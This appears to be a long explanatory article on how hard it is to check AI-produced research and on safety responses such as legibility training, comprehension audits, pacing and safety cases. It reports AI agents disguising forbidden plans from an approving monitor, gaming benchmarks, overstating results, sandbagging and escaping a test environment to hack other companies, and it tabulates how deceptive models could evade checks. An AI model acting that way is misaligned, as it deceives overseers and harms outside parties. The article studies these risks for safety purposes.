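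An agent can only improve on a benchmark that already exists, and some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They present their results as evidence about problems that researchers can already measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

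In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this training had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final result came from Petri, so this experiment lacked the independent test that the small models had.

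### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that no program could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' authors to review what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data that reaches a model for tables.

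The agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the work on tables, for example, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into most of the same problems.

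The authors had already spent months producing their own answers when they reviewed the agents' work, so their verdicts don't show that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. The AI reviews are more informative. The agents had to send their drafts to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the authors' main objections, including the one about unjustified generalisation.

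This is only weak evidence that a model can evaluate research better than it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts dismissed outright, and it listed fatal flaws among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

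The agents didn't exaggerate, however. They dropped attractive claims when experiments failed to support them, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a different experience at Epoch AI, where models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

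The models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could tell because it had measured the gains from both the human method and the models' methods. A reader with only the write-ups would have needed to rerun the experiments, and a conceptual paper might have no experiments to rerun.

Newer models may already do better on open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. As the papers improve, reviewers will find them harder to judge than the two bad ones they rejected.

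### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

An AI doing research may write the same flawed paper whether it jumped to a conclusion or hid the flaw on purpose. The difference matters because a deceptive model can choose which errors to make and when to make them.

| Check | Against honest mistakes | Against deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Works for whatever the theorem states | Still works if people understand the statement and independent checkers accept the proof |
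| Rerunning an experiment on hidden data | Works for whatever the experiment measures | Still works if the model can't reach the data or behave differently when tested |
| Auditing a random sample | Shows roughly how often the work is wrong | Easily misses rare sabotage |
| Review by another AI system | Helps if it makes different mistakes | Helps only if the reviewer isn't deceptive too |
| Past record | A fair guide to similar work | A poor guide, since a model can do good work until the stakes are high |
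| Reading the model's reasoning | Often shows where it went wrong | Works only while the model writes its intentions down |
| Experts judging a conceptual argument | Catches some errors, and more with time | Weak, since the model can pick flaws that experts tend to miss |

Suppose a model produces 1,000 results and experts can examine 50 closely. If 100 are wrong through honest mistakes, a random sample of 50 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one. If the model has sabotaged only five, the chance is about 23%, and the experts still have to recognise the sabotage. They can improve their chances by examining the results that matter most, such as code that will train the next model.

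Evaluators also need to know what to look for. In Leike's example of a backdoor planted through the randomness used in training, a developer who knows about the attack can block it by generating the random numbers herself.

Some agents in the August study made small attempts at deception. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. Most involved retesting an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that approved its code. One reasoned that it could defend copying a benchmark's format as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard.

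The monitor found these attempts largely because the agents wrote about them. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The hidden benchmark would have been harder to cheat than the monitor, because the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the benchmark's data, whatever they intended.

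A deceptive model could also do worse research than it is capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. Every proof and experiment it submits might be correct, so checking them would not reveal the sandbagging. Developers would have to test the model's abilities separately, for example by giving it problems they have already solved and noting any it unexpectedly fails.

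## How the asymmetry shapes safety strategy

Developers who can't fully check a model's work have four broad options. They can have the model produce work that is easier to check, spend more on checking, trust the model's values in work that nobody checks, or slow development until checking catches up. AI companies already use some of each. The options depend on different assumptions about how much easier it is to judge work than to do it, and they sometimes conflict.

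### Making the work easier to check

Asking a model for work that is easier to check helps if most good work has a version that a weaker reader can follow and a strong model can find that version without making the work much worse.

Formal specifications, like the one-line theorem about zlib, take this furthest. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wants to use them for much more software. The main work is deciding what to specify, which people still have to do. The approach fails if the specification leaves out something they need. For goals such as honesty, nobody knows how to write a specification.

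Where there is no formal specification, developers can train a model to write solutions that weaker readers can follow. The best-known attempt is the prover–verifier game that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
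2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This suggests that what makes a solution clear to a small model can also make it clear to a person. But people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the procedure also produced a model that was good at misleading them.

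The game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, though training for correct answers alone made the solutions harder for people to check. A developer might avoid some of this loss of accuracy by leaving the best solver as it is and training a second model to rewrite its solutions for weaker readers.

The verifier also has to learn from problems with known answers, but legibility matters most for problems without them. Google DeepMind's debate training avoided this requirement because its judge never saw the true answers. Both experiments used mathematics, where a clear solution is usually easy to confirm. In other fields, clear writing can be harder to check against the facts. For example, a report on a dam can be clear and still be wrong about the rainfall.

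### Paying for more evaluation

AI graders are the cheapest way to check more work, and they already review most code changes at the software company that doubled its output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who saw "really no choice but to ask another astra" (an OpenAI model) to read what the first had written. AI grading fails if the grader shares the model's blind spots or the model has learned to fool it.

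Outside evaluators are slower and more expensive, but they have less reason than the company's staff to want a quick release. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill for access, which could make them reluctant to report bad news.

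Graders and outsiders don't show whether a company's staff understand what they are building. There are signs that staff are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits* examined code changes in open-source AI projects and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and the pattern may differ in companies' private code.

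### How a comprehension audit would work

The proposal in *Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, is to test the staff directly, in something like the oral examination for a doctorate. Suppose a team had AI agents rewrite the software that removes duplicate documents from training data. An audit would go as follows:

1. Independent auditors with expert-level skills spend long enough at the company to learn its systems. They follow code changes, experiments and planned releases, and look for warning signs such as a fall in human review.
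2. They pick the rewritten software, either at random or because of such signs, and study its design, code and test results without telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to study work it never understood.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what the software does, why it works that way and how it can fail. An auditor might ask whether it would treat two translations of an article as duplicates. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers, and must say if they learned something only after approving the work.
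5. The auditors grade the team as a whole. For every important part of the design, the code and the way the team developed it, at least one person must have a thorough understanding. Good familiarity is enough for the experimental results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole industry struggles with that.
6. The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps by a deadline, or fails. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the software, even for internal use, until the team has put this right. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

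If the team could say only that the agents had reported a better benchmark score, it would fail.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they would rely on samples. If a share f of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 17 random audits in a quarter, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99% if 25% of contributions would fail, but only 58% if 5% would. Random audits are therefore likely to detect a general loss of understanding, but they can easily miss a single team that has stopped reading its code.

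Nobody has tried the scheme or tested its grading criteria yet. A team could understand its software well and still miss a backdoor that an AI system had hidden in it. More importantly, the scheme assumes that people can understand the work if they take the time. If AI research moves beyond what experts can follow, honest teams will fail however hard they study, and the company will have to stop or lower the standard.

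### Trusting values to generalise

Another response is to accept that people will check only a small part of what AI systems do, and to train models whose good behaviour extends to the rest. Anthropic partly relies on this approach when it trains Claude on the values in a written constitution. This is much cheaper than paying people to check everything.

Many people who expect AI to end in disaster think a model's abilities will generalise further than its alignment. On this view, a model that behaves well today would pursue some distorted version of what its developers wanted once it became more capable and met new situations. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that alignment will generalise further than abilities, because judging outcomes is easier than achieving them.

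Part of Millidge's case comes from how developers build reward models. A single small layer can turn a language model's internal representation into a score, and it needs much less training than the model that produces good answers. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people constantly write about their values. Millidge sees the same pattern in people. Young children know when things aren't going as they want long before they can do much about it, and far more adults can criticise a government than run one.

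Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging than when acting, because a judge can treat anything unfamiliar as bad, while someone trying to get something done has to explore.

These arguments are fairly strong when the judge can see the outcome, but weaker when she has to judge a plan whose outcome is still hidden. A child knows that medicine tastes bad, but she doesn't know whether it will cure her. A supervisor of AI research is often in the same position, since she only gets a report saying that a new training method makes models safer. The small layer also relies on everything the large model underneath has learned, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Caution about unfamiliar cases doesn't help when a reward model is confidently wrong, and Millidge accepts that a model trained directly against a reward model may find such cases.

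The main objection is that knowing what people value does not make a model act on it. A good con artist understands what his victims want better than most of their friends do. AI systems have already shown this gap on a small scale. In Anthropic's study of automated alignment research, a few agents knew their plans were forbidden and used their understanding of the rules to try to disguise them.

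Millidge's argument therefore gives much more reason to think that capable models will understand human values than that they will care about them. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how training instils values in an agent. If a model's values failed to generalise, developers might not find out, because the failure would be in work that nobody checked.

### Slowing to the speed of evaluation

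*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between making progress on safety, evaluating risk, and restraining AI development when safety requires it. Restraint can make sense even if evaluation is very hard, provided evaluators can use the extra time to catch up.

The idea gained support after an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast progress, said developers might have to pace it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

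An open letter from the same month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By December, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Jan Leike and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow development but didn't say when anyone should use it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual policy would deliver.

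Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another signatory, made more specific proposals in an essay on 30 November. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of them. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

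Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees are moving from teams that build frontier models to work on alignment and related projects. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

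Such steps put a company at a competitive disadvantage if it takes them alone. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by continuing while the others wait. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing.

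### Safety cases

A company that sets its pace of development according to risk needs a way to decide when it can continue. One method is the safety case, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

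In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended safety cases from deployment to training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration. The documents should cover how training prevents misaligned behaviour, how sandboxes contain the model and how monitors watch it. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. After the training team makes its case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

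The dissent is a kind of critique, so a dissent that identifies no flaws doesn't show that the safety case is sound. Judging a safety case for a very capable model also raises the same difficulties as judging conceptual alignment research.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that this makes safety cases a poor basis for pacing. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Verdicts on safety cases will therefore depend on loose judgement, under great pressure to let development continue, and dangerous models may go ahead with official approval. Even perfect verdicts could come too late. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be worse than the driver thinks. Someone might also steal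 a company's methods before it deploys anything.

The alternative is a limit that doesn't depend on judging the model. Westover suggests that companies could wait until a model is six months old before using it for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and move most of the computing power used for research on new capabilities to other work. In their illustration, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, other research (which includes safety) rises from 4% to 11%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

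Auditors can check compliance with a limit based on a date or a share of computing far more easily than they can check whether a model is safe. But such a limit applies equally to safe and dangerous models, so it can delay useful work for no benefit. It also provides no way to judge when it is safe to speed up again.

### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because only the pretraining run stops, while researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have.

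Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got similar results. The table assumes that companies keep observing the waiting period the whole time AI research is accelerating.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
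|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The wait recurs with each generation, so the total delay can be longer than a single waiting period. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of figures support each other less than they seem to because both come from the same model of AI progress, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high.

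Amodei argued in an earlier essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period alone would provide a few months by these estimates. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they expect to be too little.

These numbers reflect a disagreement about how far evaluation has to go. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks people are many years from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day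 wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), which usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, because a company that already employs hundreds of safety staff could meet Amodei's requirements more easily than a new competitor. But some of what Amodei asks for would not suit Anthropic. He says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Westover also fears regulatory capture, but for nearly the opposite reason: weak rules would let dangerous development continue.

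### Where the responses conflict

Faster generation can cancel out improvements in checking. Suppose a company's reviewers have just enough time to check everything its agents write. The company then trains the agents to write more clearly, which halves the time each review takes, but it also triples their output. A third of the work now goes unchecked. The software company's experience is consistent with this, since its code changes multiplied much faster than its reviewers.

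Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The AI agents that worked on weak-to-strong training cost about $22 an hour each. A company with a fixed budget may be tempted to buy more agent time, which produces results every day, instead of paying experts to spend weeks on a better test.

Companies also need graders for both training and safety cases. Once an AI grader or a legibility verifier has supplied rewards for training a model, it is no longer an independent judge of that model. A company therefore has to reserve some graders for its safety cases and accept that its models will learn less.

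Relying on a strong student model to generalise beyond its weaker teacher is hard to combine with training it to convince that teacher. The student can outperform the teacher only by sometimes disagreeing with it. If training rewards answers that the teacher finds convincing, some correct disagreements will lose reward because the teacher can't follow them. A developer who drops that reward keeps the student's disagreements but has no easy way to tell which ones are correct.

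Slowing down conflicts with the plan to have AI do alignment research, at least if the limits are broad. Amodei's waiting period is meant to avoid this conflict by covering only research that makes future models more capable, but that research will be hard to separate from alignment research. For example, a better way to train a strong model on weak labels would help people supervise it and would probably also make it more useful, so the company would have to decide whether its newest model may work on that during the first 14 days.
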